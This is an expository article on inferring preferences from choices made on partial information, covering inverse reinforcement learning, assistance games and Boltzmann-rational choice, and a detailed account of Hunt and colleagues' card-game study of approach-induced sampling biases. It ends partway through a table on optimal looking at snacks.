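# Learning how people sample information, in order to infer what they prefer

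## Inferring preferences from choices made on partial information

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists infer preferences from purchases, recommender system designers from clicks, and language model developers from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. The task is harder because people mostly choose without looking at everything relevant, and what they do look at depends partly on which option they already lean towards.

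A shopper choosing between several laptops likes one from the start, reads reviews of only that one, finds them good enough and buys it. An observer who sees the purchase concludes that she prefers this laptop to all the others. The observer may be wrong, because the shopper never found out what the others were like, and one of them might have suited her better by her own standards. Her purchase depended on her preferences, her prior beliefs and which reviews she read, but the observer attributes it to her preferences alone.

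### Reward functions, and two ways to learn them

A reward function describes what a person wants by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes she likes more. For the shopper, an outcome is life with a particular laptop, so her reward function would express how much she cares about battery life, weight and noise. The numbers depend on what the laptop turns out to be like, so she can have settled preferences and still not know which laptop scores highest.

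In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer, usually a computer program, infers a reward function from an actor's behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 formulation of the task, which is to measure an actor's behaviour over time and determine the reward function that the actor is optimising. This formulation assumes that the behaviour is the best available. Even with that assumption, more than one reward function usually fits the behaviour. For example, a reward function that gives every outcome the same number makes any behaviour optimal. The observer therefore needs extra information to choose among the candidates, such as a prior probability for each.

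In IRL the observer only watches, whereas in an assistance game the observer also acts. The person and the machine receive the same payoff, determined by the person's reward function. The person knows this function, while the machine starts with only a probability distribution over what it might be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who introduced the model as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" in a paper of that title, use morning coffee to explain why the payoff takes this form. A robot that watches someone make coffee should learn that the person wants coffee, rather than come to want coffee itself.

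Because the two players share a payoff, both benefit when the person teaches and the machine learns, so a designer doesn't have to add teaching or learning as a separate goal. The paper also proves that acting like a lone expert, as IRL assumes people do, is generally not the person's best strategy. She may do better by giving up some reward now to show the machine more about what she wants.

Early work on assistance games assumed that people know both their own preferences and the state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, point out that past analyses let both the person and the machine see the full state, and they study games in which each sees only part of it. The laptop shopper's choice should be modeled as a game of this kind.

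### The Boltzmann-rational choice rule

To reason backwards from a choice to a reward function, an observer needs a human model: an assumption about how a person's preferences and information produce behaviour. A model in which people always pick the best option is too brittle, because a single slip of the finger would rule out the true reward function for good. The usual remedy is to suppose that people are Boltzmann-rational. Such a person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a rationality parameter, written $\beta$:

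$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, V(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, V(c'))}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the expected reward of option $c$, and the sum runs over all the options. With two options, A and B, only the gap between their values matters:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(V(A) - V(B)))}$$

If A is better by 1 and $\beta$ is 1, the person chooses A with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. That probability is 0.5 at $\beta = 0$ and about 0.95 at $\beta = 3$, and it approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows. The formula depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the gap between the options, so choices between A and B alone cannot distinguish a consistent chooser with weak preferences from an inconsistent chooser with strong ones.

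*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function from the choice. The observer multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed choice under that function, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If there are two equally likely candidates, one giving A a reward 1 higher than B and the other the reverse, and $\beta$ is 1, then a purchase of A raises the probability of the first candidate from 0.5 to 0.73. A second purchase raises it to 0.88. This calculation treats the two purchases as independent evidence of what the shopper wants. If she skipped the reviews of B both times, the observer learns rather less from the second purchase than the calculation implies.

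Some choices don't help an observer infer what a person prefers. If laptop A is the single best buy both for someone who cares about battery life and for someone who cares about silence, buying it doesn't show which of the two the buyer cares about. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, prove more generally that when one action is optimal under two goals, an observer who models the person as a Boltzmann-rational expert working alone can't become certain of the true goal from that action, however large a $\beta$ the observer assumes.

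The Boltzmann rule is used partly for convenience, but it can also be derived from principles. Jeon and colleagues start from a person who satisfices, meaning that she comes on average within some fixed margin of the best reward. They show that the Boltzmann rule is the maximum-entropy distribution fitting that description, which means it adds the least further structure. A wider margin corresponds to a lower $\beta$. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the rule as the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that trains language models on people's comparisons of their outputs, and notes that standard approaches treat $\beta$ as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

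### Information sampling and what it is worth

So far we have assumed that the person already knows the values $V(c)$, but in practice she has to find them out. Information sampling is choosing what to look at, in what order, and when to stop, before making a choice. A person can make each of these decisions well or badly.

The measure used here is the value of information, which is the expected gain from making the later choice with a piece of information rather than without it, before subtracting the cost of getting it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* lists several ways to measure this gain, including expected money, expected utility and the highest price one should pay for the information. We use units of reward.

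For example, suppose the shopper's favourite, laptop A, has an expected value to her of 6, and reading its reviews would change that to 5.8 or 6.2 with equal probability. Laptop B is equally likely to be worth 3 or 8 to her, so its expected value is 5.5, and she would learn which by reading its reviews. If she reads nothing, she buys A and expects 6. If she reads A's reviews, she still buys A, because even 5.8 is more than 5.5, and her average stays at 6. The reviews of A therefore have no value for her decision. If she reads B's reviews instead, half the time she learns that B is worth 8 and buys it, and half the time she learns that it is worth 3 and buys A. Her average rises to 7, so the reviews of B have a value of 1.

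If the time and tedium of reading either set of reviews lower her payoff by 0.3, reading about B leaves her 0.7 better off on average and reading about A leaves her 0.3 worse off. An optimal sampler, a hypothetical agent that samples and chooses to maximise expected payoff, would read about B and then stop. Before any such deduction, the value of information is never negative for somebody deciding alone, because she can always ignore what she has learned. Emmons and colleagues cite this as a classic theorem.

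In the story, she read about A. She might still have enjoyed the reading, or felt surer of her purchase afterwards, and the calculation leaves out these benefits.

### Three assumptions inside "rational human"

An observer who models the shopper as rational usually makes three assumptions at once. The *knowledge assumption* is that she knows the facts relevant to her choice. The *search assumption* is that she searches optimally for any facts she lacks, given the time, effort or money this takes. The *choice assumption* is that she chooses well given what she has gathered. Somebody who satisfies the knowledge assumption has nothing left to search for, which may be why the search assumption so often goes unstated. The shopper violates the first two assumptions but satisfies the third, because A was the better bet given what she had read.

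Boltzmann noise relaxes only the choice assumption. With the same numbers, suppose that the reviews of A came out at 6.2 and that B, which she did not look into, is worth 8. Her own beliefs put A ahead by 0.7, so at $\beta = 1$ she buys A with probability 0.67. An observer who has her exact reward function but assumes that she knows the facts puts A behind by 1.8 and gives the purchase a probability of 0.14. Raising $\beta$ widens the gap, and at $\beta = 5$ the real probability is 0.97 while the observer's is about 1 in 8,000. Lowering $\beta$ does not help enough, because for any $\beta$ above zero the rule gives the worse of two options a probability below one half. So if many shoppers with her tastes and habits buy A most of the time, an observer with this model can fit their purchases only by concluding that they want what A offers more than what B offers.

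Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model noise and other departures from rationality as changes to the Bellman equation, which is used in planning. The equation computes how good a situation is by taking the best available action and adding its immediate reward to the value of the situation it leads to. Boltzmann rationality changes only the choice of the best action, replacing it with a softened version. Other departures change other parts of the equation. Optimism distorts the probabilities of what will happen next, loss aversion distorts the rewards, and short-sightedness reduces how much the future counts. Their catalogue covers planning but not search, because the people they simulate always see what situation they are in.

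There are two reasonable defences of the Boltzmann rule. The first is that the observer could apply it to the search as well, by treating "read the reviews of B" as an action with its own value. This allows for mistakes in searching, but they would scatter around the best search, with worse mistakes less likely, and two sources of equal value that took equal effort to consult would get equal attention. It would not produce a consistent bias towards investigating the favourite. The second defence is that the rule already accounts for search. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, mention a justification borrowed from thermodynamics, in which people must use energy to investigate which option is best. On that reading, $\beta$ does reflect how much a person finds out, but a single number can't also record which laptop she investigated. Zhi-Xuan and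 colleagues themselves conclude that noisy rationality does not capture the systematic ways in which people depart from the optimum.

### The chain from preference to choice

A fuller human model covers both how the shopper samples information and how she chooses. Her reward function and prior beliefs influence what she samples, and what she finds updates her beliefs. She then chooses based on her updated beliefs and the same reward function.

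| Link | In the laptop case | Does an observer usually see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | How much she cares about battery life, weight and noise | No; this is what the observer wants to infer |
| Prior beliefs | Her hunch that A is good | No |
| Sampling | She opens the reviews of A and skips those of B | Sometimes, for instance when a shop logs page visits |
| Updated beliefs | A is worth 6.2; B is still somewhere between bad and excellent | No |
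| Choice | She buys A | Yes |

When only the choice is observed, different combinations of the hidden links can explain it equally well. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a simulated diner who takes a long route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt her, or she may have wanted noodles and headed for a shop she didn't know was closed. Their model drops the knowledge assumption. The diner has probabilistic beliefs, updates them by Bayes' rule when she observes something, and then chooses by the Boltzmann rule using the updated beliefs. The model keeps most of the search assumption, because the diner takes her future observations into account when she plans.

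A person who samples in a biased way can still end up with unbiased beliefs, provided that she updates them correctly, as Hunt, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) note in *Approach-Induced Biases in Human Information Sampling*. The shopper, for example, is right that B could be anything from 3 to 8; she just never narrowed it down. Biased sampling can still affect choices. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* reports experiments on simple perceptual judgements in which people preferred to sample evidence for what they already believed. This affected their later choices only when they were free to decide what to sample.

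Hunt and colleagues compared 32,445 players of a smartphone card game with an optimal sampler and found three departures from it. They call them approach-induced biases, because each depends on which option the person is currently inclined to pick:

- *Favourite-sampling* ("sampling the favorite" in their paper) is looking further at the option one already leans towards, even when another source would be more useful.
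- *Positive evidence approach* is stopping the search sooner after evidence for picking an option than after equally strong evidence against it.
- *Rejecting unsampled options* is being less likely to choose an option after declining to look at it, with the evidence unchanged.

Favourite-sampling and positive evidence approach violate the search assumption. Rejecting unsampled options is a failure of choice. Boltzmann noise relaxes the assumption that people choose rationally, but it cannot reproduce this failure, because declining to look does not change the person's evidence. The Boltzmann rule therefore gives the same probabilities whether or not the person has just declined to look.

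## Measuring sampling biases against an optimal sampler

To show that people search badly, an experimenter has to know what a good search looks like. This is nearly impossible when people are shopping for laptops, because nobody can write down everything a shopper believes or everything a review might contain. Hunt and colleagues avoided this problem by using a card game small enough for a computer to find the best move in every position.

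### The card game

Four cards lie face down in two rows of two, and the player bets on one of the rows. In the MULTIPLY BIG condition, she wins if the cards in her row have the larger product. Each card is equally likely to have any value from 1 to 10, independently of the others.

She turns over a first card for free. Row A is the row containing that card, and row B is the other row. Only one card is available next, which is the other card in row A on some trials and a card in row B on others. Hunt and colleagues call these AA trials and AB trials. She can pay 10 points to turn that card over, then 15 for either of the two remaining cards, and then 20 for the last one. After any card, she can guess the winning row for free, which ends the trial. A correct guess wins 60 points and a wrong one loses 50, and either way she also pays for the cards she bought.

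The game has six conditions, which combine three scoring rules with two goals. Under MULTIPLY the player compares the products of the rows, under ADD she compares their sums, and under FIND she looks for the row with the most extreme card. The goal is either BIG or SMALL. In ADD SMALL, for example, the row with the smaller sum wins.

The game was part of The Great Brain Experiment, a free smartphone app from University College London. People opened it by tapping the question "Am I a risk-taker?". The 32,445 adult players made over three million decisions. One play took less than five minutes and had 22 trials, 11 in each of two randomly drawn conditions. People learned the game quickly, and their average winnings levelled off after about four trials.

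### Calculating the best move

Hunt and colleagues calculated the optimal sampler by dynamic programming, which means solving the last decision first and working backwards. A position $s$ consists of the cards the player can see. If she guesses, the position is worth

$$Q(s, \text{guess}) = 60\,p_{\text{win}} - 50\,p_{\text{lose}} - c(s)$$

where $p_{\text{win}}$ and $p_{\text{lose}}$ are the chances that her guess is right or wrong and $c(s)$ is what she has already spent on cards. If she buys another card, it could show any of ten values with equal probability, so the move is worth the average over the ten positions she might land in:

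$$Q(s, \text{sample}) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} 0.1\; Q^*(s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the position after the new card shows value $i$, and $Q^*(s_i)$ is the value of the best move in that position, either guessing or buying another card. The price of the new card doesn't appear separately because $c(s_i)$ already includes it.

The value of a position depends on the positions that can follow it, so the calculation has to start with all four cards face up, when there is nothing left to buy. The player then knows the answer and has spent 45 points, so she makes 60 − 45 = 15. The computer works backwards from these positions to find the values with three cards showing, then two, then one.

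The paper's example is a 2 in MULTIPLY BIG on an AA trial. Row A's product can then be at most 20. Leaving out ties, row B wins in 738 of the 966 possible combinations of the three hidden cards, a probability of 0.764. Guessing row B is therefore worth 0.764 × 60 − 0.236 × 50, or 34 points.

Hunt and colleagues put the value of buying the other card in row A at 28.8 points. To see why, suppose the second card is a 10, which makes row A's product 20. Row B then wins 54 times out of 96, and a guess is worth only 1.9 points after the 10 already spent. The player can instead spend 15 points to see a card in row B. If it is a 1 or a 2, row B can't win, so she guesses row A and ends up with 60 − 25 = 35. If it is a 10, row B wins eight times out of nine and a guess is worth 22.8. If it is anything from 3 to 9, the outcome is so uncertain that she does best to buy the last card as well and end up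 with 15. The average of these ten results is 19.8, which is more than the 1.9 from guessing immediately, so she should keep looking.

The same reasoning for every possible second card gives the following values:

| Second card in row A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best next move | guess | guess | guess | guess | guess | sample | sample | sample | sample | sample |
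| Value in points | 48.9 | 44.3 | 38.5 | 31.7 | 23.6 | 21.4 | 20.5 | 19.6 | 19.5 | 19.8 |

Their average is 28.8. The optimal sampler therefore guesses row B at once, for an expected gain of 5.2 points over buying the card. Seeing the card is worth a little under 5 points before subtracting its 10-point price.

After a middling first card, it is better to keep sampling than to guess. After a 5 in ADD BIG, the better guess is right only 54% of the time and is worth about 9 points, whereas a player who buys every card is sure of 15. The advantage of guessing over sampling is U-shaped in the value of the first card, because a very high or very low card makes the better guess much more likely to be right. In the MULTIPLY conditions, the row of the next card also matters a little. If the first card in row A is a 1, the row's product must be between 1 and 10, so seeing its other card adds little.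 If the first card is a 10, the product could be anything from 10 to 100, so the other card in row A becomes the more useful one to see.

Players' choices also had roughly this U shape. Hunt and colleagues show that a much simpler rule, which compares the first card with the average card, produces a similar pattern, so players need not have been doing dynamic programming in their heads.

Other studies of information gathering also compare people with an optimal sampler. *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* (2026) describes an experiment in which people uncovered hidden dots one at a time before choosing between two patches. The researchers again used dynamic programming to find an optimal policy, but they had to make assumptions about the penalty each extra look carried for the participant. The card game has an advantage here because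 its penalty for information is in the same points that players are trying to win.

### Why the game has mirrored goals

Suppose the first card is again a 2 on an AA trial, but the condition is MULTIPLY SMALL. Row A now wins with probability 0.764. A guess is still worth 34 points and another card 28.8, because the player has learned exactly as much about which row has the larger product. The optimal sampler therefore looks at the same cards and stops at the same points in MULTIPLY BIG and MULTIPLY SMALL, but guesses the opposite row. The same holds for ADD BIG and ADD SMALL.

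Any difference in how people sample under the two goals is therefore a departure from optimal sampling, and an experimenter can detect it without knowing how far people are from the optimum overall. Players bought fewer cards than the optimal sampler, but a dislike of buying cards or a mistaken belief about what is in the deck would affect sampling equally under both goals, so neither would produce a difference between them. The mirrored design also controls for the possibility that big numbers attract more attention, since that alone would draw players to the high cards whether they were trying to pick the bigger row or the smaller one.

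The comparison fails for the FIND conditions. Suppose the first card is a 10. In FIND BIGGEST, row A can at worst tie. In FIND SMALLEST, the same card is less informative because row A's smallest card could still be the hidden one; leaving out ties, the better guess wins about 68% of the time. The optimal sampler would then behave differently under the two goals, so a difference in people's behaviour would not be evidence of a bias. Comparing a 10 in FIND BIGGEST with a 1 in FIND SMALLEST would make the cards equally informative, but both are good news about their rows, so the comparison would no longer show whether people react differently to good and bad news.

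### Positive evidence approach

A 9 is evidence for choosing row A in MULTIPLY BIG and equally strong evidence against it in MULTIPLY SMALL. Players guessed sooner after seeing a 9 in MULTIPLY BIG than in MULTIPLY SMALL, and the pattern reversed for low cards. This would be expected if people stop early when the evidence favors the row they are looking at.

To measure this, Hunt and colleagues compared the probability of guessing after the first card between the two goals, separately for each card value. For the values 6 to 10 they subtracted the probability in MULTIPLY SMALL from that in MULTIPLY BIG, and for the values 1 to 5 they did the reverse, so a positive difference always means more guessing after favourable evidence. They then summed the ten differences. An optimal sampler would score 0. Players scored 0.42 on AA trials (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.54) and 0.70 on AB trials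 (0.62 to 0.79). In the ADD conditions they scored 0.52 (0.40 to 0.64) and 0.79 (0.70 to 0.89), respectively. The intervals come from recalculating each statistic on 1,000 random samples of 10,000 plays.

The AB figures probably mix two habits. If the first card favours row A, the only card for sale on an AB trial is in row B. The player may guess because she has seen enough good news about A or because she has little interest in looking at B, and the statistic can't separate the two. On AA trials the card for sale is in row A, so the two habits have opposite effects. After good news, a player who merely liked looking at her favourite row would buy the card and guess less often. Players still guessed more often, so the AA figure, though smaller, is cleaner evidence that people stop early on good news.

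The graph of this result first appeared in the original article under the wrong title. *Correction* (Hunt, Rutledge and colleagues, 2017) changed the panel's title from "Sampling the favorite" to "Positive evidence approach" but did not alter any data or results.

### Favourite-sampling

After buying the second card on an AB trial, the player has seen one card in each row and can choose where to look next. The optimal sampler's choice depends on the scoring rule. In the ADD conditions, the two hidden cards are equally useful because each can shift the difference between the sums by the same range of amounts. In the MULTIPLY conditions, the row with the higher visible card is generally the better choice because its hidden card affects the product more. This holds even when the goal is to find the smaller product, which many players may have found counterintuitive.

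Suppose row A shows an 8 and row B a 4. By the method above, guessing now has an expected value of 26.8 points, turning over the other card in row A 27.8, and turning over the other card in row B 20.7. Under MULTIPLY BIG, row A is the favourite, so a player who samples her favourite makes the best choice. Under MULTIPLY SMALL, row B is the favourite, and if she samples it, her expected score is about 7 points lower than if she had sampled row A and about 6 points lower than if she had guessed.

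Players tended to look in the row with the higher card in MULTIPLY BIG and the row with the lower card in MULTIPLY SMALL, which in each case was the row they were about to choose. To measure this, Hunt and colleagues calculated how much more often players looked in the higher row under the BIG goal than under the SMALL goal for each pair of visible cards. They added up these differences separately for pairs with a clear favourite (cards at least 4 apart) and pairs 1 to 3 apart. In the MULTIPLY conditions, the totals were 12.35 (interval 10.55 to 14.01) with a clear favourite and 7.21 (5.85 to 8.48) without one. In the ADD conditions, they were 11.93 (10.39 to 13.51) and 6.86 (5.61 to 8.14).

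The goal thus shifted where people looked about as much in ADD as in MULTIPLY, although in ADD looking at the favourite is no worse than looking at the other row. The ADD result shows that people habitually break ties by looking at the favourite. This habit loses them points only in MULTIPLY SMALL.

The totals for a clear favourite also come from an unusual set of decisions, because they include only trials on which the player bought a third card. In the ADD conditions, an optimal sampler with one card showing in each row and a gap of 4 or more would always guess instead. At a gap of exactly 4, guessing is worth 32.4 points and buying a third card is worth 25.8, and guessing is better still at wider gaps. The figure of 11.93 therefore describes players who bought a card when they would have done better to guess. They may have been more anxious for reassurance than the average player, or less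 attentive, so players who had stopped by then might not have looked in the same place.

*Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* reports a similar pattern in perception experiments. People who were more confident in their first choice favoured it more strongly in their later sampling. Confidence isn't the same as the gap between two cards, but in both cases the bias grew as the favourite became clearer.

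Without mirrored goals, it is hard to tell a bias towards the favourite from good sampling, as a later study illustrates. Kaanders, Nili and colleagues (2021), in *Medial frontal cortex activity predicts information sampling in economic choice*, had 30 people choose between two gambles in a brain scanner. Each gamble offered a number of points with some probability of winning them, and participants had learned beforehand which pictures stood for which amounts and probabilities. After seeing two of the four pictures, they could buy a third for 3 points and the fourth for 6. When the first two pictures showed the same attribute of both gambles, people who bought a third tended to take it from the gamble that looked better so far. This fits favourite-sampling, but the expected payoff of a gamble is again a product and the only goal was to pick the better one, so participants were in much the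 same position as someone playing MULTIPLY BIG. The favourite was also usually the more informative gamble to sample, so a good sampler would have shown the same preference.

### Rejecting unsampled options

Hunt and colleagues detected this bias without mirrored goals by comparing AA trials with AB trials within the same condition, among players who had guessed after the first card. If the first card is a 5 in ADD BIG, the player knows the same things on both kinds of trial. The only difference is whether she has just declined a card in row A or in row B.

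Players were less likely to choose the row they had just declined to look at. We can measure this bias as the probability of choosing row A on AB trials minus the probability of choosing it on AA trials, summed over the ten possible first cards. It was 0.21 in ADD BIG (interval 0.10 to 0.32), 0.30 in ADD SMALL (0.18 to 0.41), 0.24 in MULTIPLY BIG (0.12 to 0.35) and 0.27 in MULTIPLY SMALL (0.15 to 0.39). The FIND conditions are usable here because each comparison stays within one goal. The bias was 0.22 when the goal was to find the biggest card (0.11 to 0.35) and 0.21 when it was to find the smallest (0.09 to 0.34). The bias was strongest with middling cards, when players were close to indifferent between the rows.

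Hunt and colleagues favour the explanation that players decline a card because they are already leaning away from its row. This fits the data at least as well as the explanation that declining a card puts players off the row. Two players who see the same 5 may lean in different directions for no good reason. The one who leans away from row A is less interested in seeing a card from it, so she declines the card and then chooses row B. Her inclination would then explain both decisions, and declining the card would have no effect of its own. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to prevent some players, chosen at random, from looking at the card and see whether they still turned against the row.

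### How large the biases are

A reader who sees 12.35 next to 0.42 could easily conclude that favourite-sampling is thirty times as strong as positive evidence approach. Part of that ratio, a factor of about four, arises only because the first figure adds up 42 differences and the second adds up 10. Dividing by the number of differences gives figures in ordinary units of probability:

| Bias | Condition | Statistic | Differences added up | Average difference |
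|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive evidence approach, AA trials | MULTIPLY | 0.42 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Positive evidence approach, AB trials | MULTIPLY | 0.70 | 10 | 0.07 |
| Rejecting unsampled options | all six | 0.21 to 0.30 | 10 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Favourite-sampling, cards at least 4 apart | MULTIPLY | 12.35 | 42 | 0.29 |
| Favourite-sampling, cards 1 to 3 apart | MULTIPLY | 7.21 | 48 | 0.15 |

Favourite-sampling is still by far the largest of the three biases. Its average difference of 0.29 would arise if, for example, players looked in the higher row about 65% of the time under the BIG goal and 35% under the SMALL goal. The other two biases shift behaviour by a few percentage points and would have been hard to distinguish from chance with fewer players.

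Even the averages are only roughly comparable, because they cover different groups of players. Positive evidence approach covers everybody who has seen one card, rejecting unsampled options covers only those who then guessed, and favourite-sampling covers only those who went on to buy a third card. Each sum also gives every card value or pair of values the same weight, regardless of how often players faced it. The figures also don't measure points lost. When stopping and sampling are about equally good, a four-percentage-point shift in the probability of stopping loses a player almost no points.

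### The link to Pavlovian approach

Hunt and colleagues suspected that the three biases all came from Pavlovian approach, a tendency to move towards things associated with reward, whether or not doing so helps. Animals, for instance, learn to approach something to get a reward more easily than they learn to avoid something to get one. The same tendency might lead people to look at the option they expect to choose, just as it leads them to reach for it.

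The same app offered a way to check, because many people had also played a gambling game in it. *Risk Taking for Potential Reward Decreases across the Lifespan* (Rutledge, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) describes the game. Each play had 30 choices between a certain outcome and a gamble with two equally likely results. In 11 choices the player could only gain, for instance when choosing between a sure 45 points and an even chance of 95 or nothing. In another 11 the player could only lose, and in the remaining 8 the choice was between nothing and a gamble that could either gain or lose points.

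They modelled the choices with a formula that adds a fixed pull towards gambling to the usual comparison of values. When the pull $\beta_{\text{gain}}$ is zero or positive, the probability of gambling for a gain is

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \beta_{\text{gain}} + \frac{1 - \beta_{\text{gain}}}{1 + \exp(-\mu\,(U_{\text{gamble}} - U_{\text{certain}}))}$$

where the $U$ terms are the subjective values of the two options and $\mu$ measures how consistently the player follows them. If $\beta_{\text{gain}}$ is 0.1, she takes the gamble at least a tenth of the time however poor it is. A negative value works in reverse and sets a ceiling on how often she gambles. A separate parameter, $\beta_{\text{loss}}$, does the same job for choices between losses.

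Among 25,189 players, this model described choices better than a standard one with only risk aversion, loss aversion and noise. Rutledge and colleagues also found that $\beta_{\text{gain}}$ declined with age. In an earlier experiment, a drug that raises dopamine levels increased $\beta_{\text{gain}}$ without affecting the other parameters. These results give some reason to think that $\beta_{\text{gain}}$ reflects something real about people, rather than just fitting variation that the other parameters fail to explain.

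Hunt and colleagues subtracted $\beta_{\text{loss}}$ from $\beta_{\text{gain}}$ for each of the 21,866 people who had played both games, and split the group at the median difference. They then fitted a simple behavioural model, with a parameter for each bias, to each half's card play. Positive evidence approach and favourite-sampling were larger in the half with the stronger pull towards gains, in both ADD and MULTIPLY. The bias towards rejecting unsampled options was considerably larger in that half in ADD, but slightly smaller in MULTIPLY.

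This is modest support for a common source. Hunt and colleagues call the effect relatively small and suggest that this may be partly because both games were short. That is plausible, since 30 gambles are not many for estimating several parameters per person, and sorting people into the wrong half would shrink any real difference between the halves. Short games explain the reversal less well. Players rejected unsampled options about as much in MULTIPLY as in ADD, but in MULTIPLY a stronger pull towards gains was not associated with more of this bias. The comparison is also only a correlation between two games on the same phone. Hunt and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which points become something unpleasant that players want to avoid. If Pavlovian approach causes the biases, they should then reverse.

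Their suggestion that dopamine is involved is even more tentative, because it rests on the gambling game, and nobody measured or changed dopamine levels in the card players. The card-game biases might also be smaller with money at stake, if they have the same source as the Pavlovian parameters in the gambling game. Rutledge and colleagues report that those parameters were smaller in people who gambled for money than in the app's unpaid players.

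### Differences between people

Some people turn over many more cards than others. Hunt and colleagues measured this by calculating how many more or fewer cards each player turned over than the optimal sampler would have. Players who turned over few cards in one play also turned over few in the next, whichever conditions they got. Older players and those with more education turned over more cards. Winnings rose with education but fell with age, so the people who gathered the most information did not always win the most.

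Zech, Waltmann and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring self-regulation in everyday life*, tested how stable the trait is in 488 people with mild to moderate alcohol use disorder. Participants played 21 trials of the version in which the larger sum wins, then played again the same day. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, was 0.78, the highest among the study's four smartphone tasks. A test of response inhibition reached 0.51, and the measures of working memory no more than 0.43. When Zech and colleagues analysed both sessions in a single model, reliability for the card game rose to 0.91, and it was still 0.84 for the 373 people who played again three weeks later. The joint model pulls each person's two scores towards that person's average, which removes noise but also makes the sessions look more alike, so 0.78 is the more conservative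 estimate. How much people sampled was also largely unrelated to their performance on the memory and inhibition tasks and to their willingness to take risks.

How much people look is separate from where they look and when good news stops them. In the original data, the half of players with the stronger Pavlovian pull turned over 0.0066 more cards per trial than the other half, a negligible difference. The measure that Zech and colleagues call "sampling bias" concerns the amount of sampling. Their version of the game had only one goal, so they could not have distinguished a liking for the favourite row from a liking for high cards.

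It is therefore still unclear whether a given person has a stable tendency to sample her favourite. One play of the original game covers two of the six conditions. If every pair of conditions is equally likely, only 2 plays in 15 contain both halves of a matched pair, and those have just 11 trials under each goal. Hunt and colleagues had to pool thousands of players to see the biases, and they suggest that a longer version of the game might reveal them in individuals. An average shift of four percentage points could mean that nearly everyone stops too soon on good news slightly more often, or that one player in ten does so 40 percentage points more often and the rest show no shift.

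## Deciding whether a sampling pattern is a bias

Players of the card game turned over fewer cards than the optimal sampler would have. The optimal sampler only maximizes points, whereas players may also mind the time and tedium of turning over cards. When Hunt and colleagues subtracted an extra 5 points per card from the optimal sampler's score to represent this, the average shortfall disappeared, so a modeller may not need a separate parameter for impatience to explain it.

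The extra cost can change which move is best late in the game. With three cards showing, the last one costs 20 points and makes a win certain, so buying it brings 40 points, not counting what the player has already spent. If the better guess is right with probability $p$, guessing brings an average of $60p - 50(1-p)$, or $110p - 50$. Buying is therefore better when $p$ is below 0.82. If buying the card also involves 5 points of tedium, the threshold drops to 0.77. A player who guesses at $p = 0.8$ is therefore sampling too little if we ignore tedium, but making the best move if we include it.

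Nobody measured how tedious the players found the cards, so the 5-point estimate may be too high or too low. But a value around that size is plausible enough that the shortfall alone is weak evidence of a bias.

### Why costs and mistaken beliefs cannot explain the three biases

Players may also have misunderstood the deck. Hunt and colleagues suggest that some may not have realised it contained ones, because an ordinary deck has aces instead. Others may have thought the average card was 5 rather than 5.5. Giving the optimal sampler such mistaken beliefs changed how it traded off guessing against sampling, but never produced positive evidence approach, favourite-sampling or rejection of unsampled options.

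The mirrored goals rule out the first two whatever the player believes about the deck. Let $p(s)$ be the probability, by her own beliefs, that row A has the larger product once she has seen the cards $s$. Leaving out ties, the better guess is worth the same under either goal:

$$110\,\max(p(s),\,1-p(s)) - 50 - c(s)$$

Here $c(s)$ includes her private costs as well as the price of the cards. The same holds for every possible later position, so the best way to sample cannot depend on the goal, even for a player who thinks the deck has no ones. Declining a card also cannot change which guess is better, because it leaves $p(s)$ the same.

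This argument assumes that costs and beliefs don't change with the goal. The app assigned conditions at random, so players' prior beliefs about cards should have been similar under both goals. A modeller could still reproduce favourite-sampling by assuming that players find it less tedious to look at the row they currently favour. But some set of costs would make almost any behaviour optimal, so without evidence for this cost beyond the behaviour it is meant to explain, the assumption only redescribes the bias.

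### When looking at favourites is optimal

The card game has only two rows. With three or more options there is a good reason to concentrate on the front-runners, as Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, show with a model of people choosing snacks. In the model, a person starts with a rough belief about what each snack is worth to her. Each tenth of a second spent looking at a snack gives her one noisy sample $x$ of its value. If her current estimate is $\mu$ and its precision (one divided by its variance) is $\lambda$, she updates them by Bayes' rule:

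$$\lambda' = \lambda + \frac{1}{\sigma_x^2}, \qquad \mu' = \frac{\lambda\mu + x/\sigma_x^2}{\lambda'}$$

Here $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the noise. Every sample carries a small penalty, and the penalty is larger when she moves her eyes to another snack. When she stops, she takes the snack with the highest estimate.

A look is useful only if it might change which snack she takes. Suppose her estimates are 6, 5 and 4, and she has time for one more look. The look would shift her estimate of the snack she looks at by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $s = 1$. If the shift has to exceed a gap $d$ to change her choice, the expected gain from looking is $s\,\phi(d/s) - d\,\Phi(-d/s)$, where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions.

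| Snack | Estimate | What would change her choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 6 | A fall of more than 1 | 0.083 |
| Runner-up | 5 | A rise of more than 1 | 0.083 |
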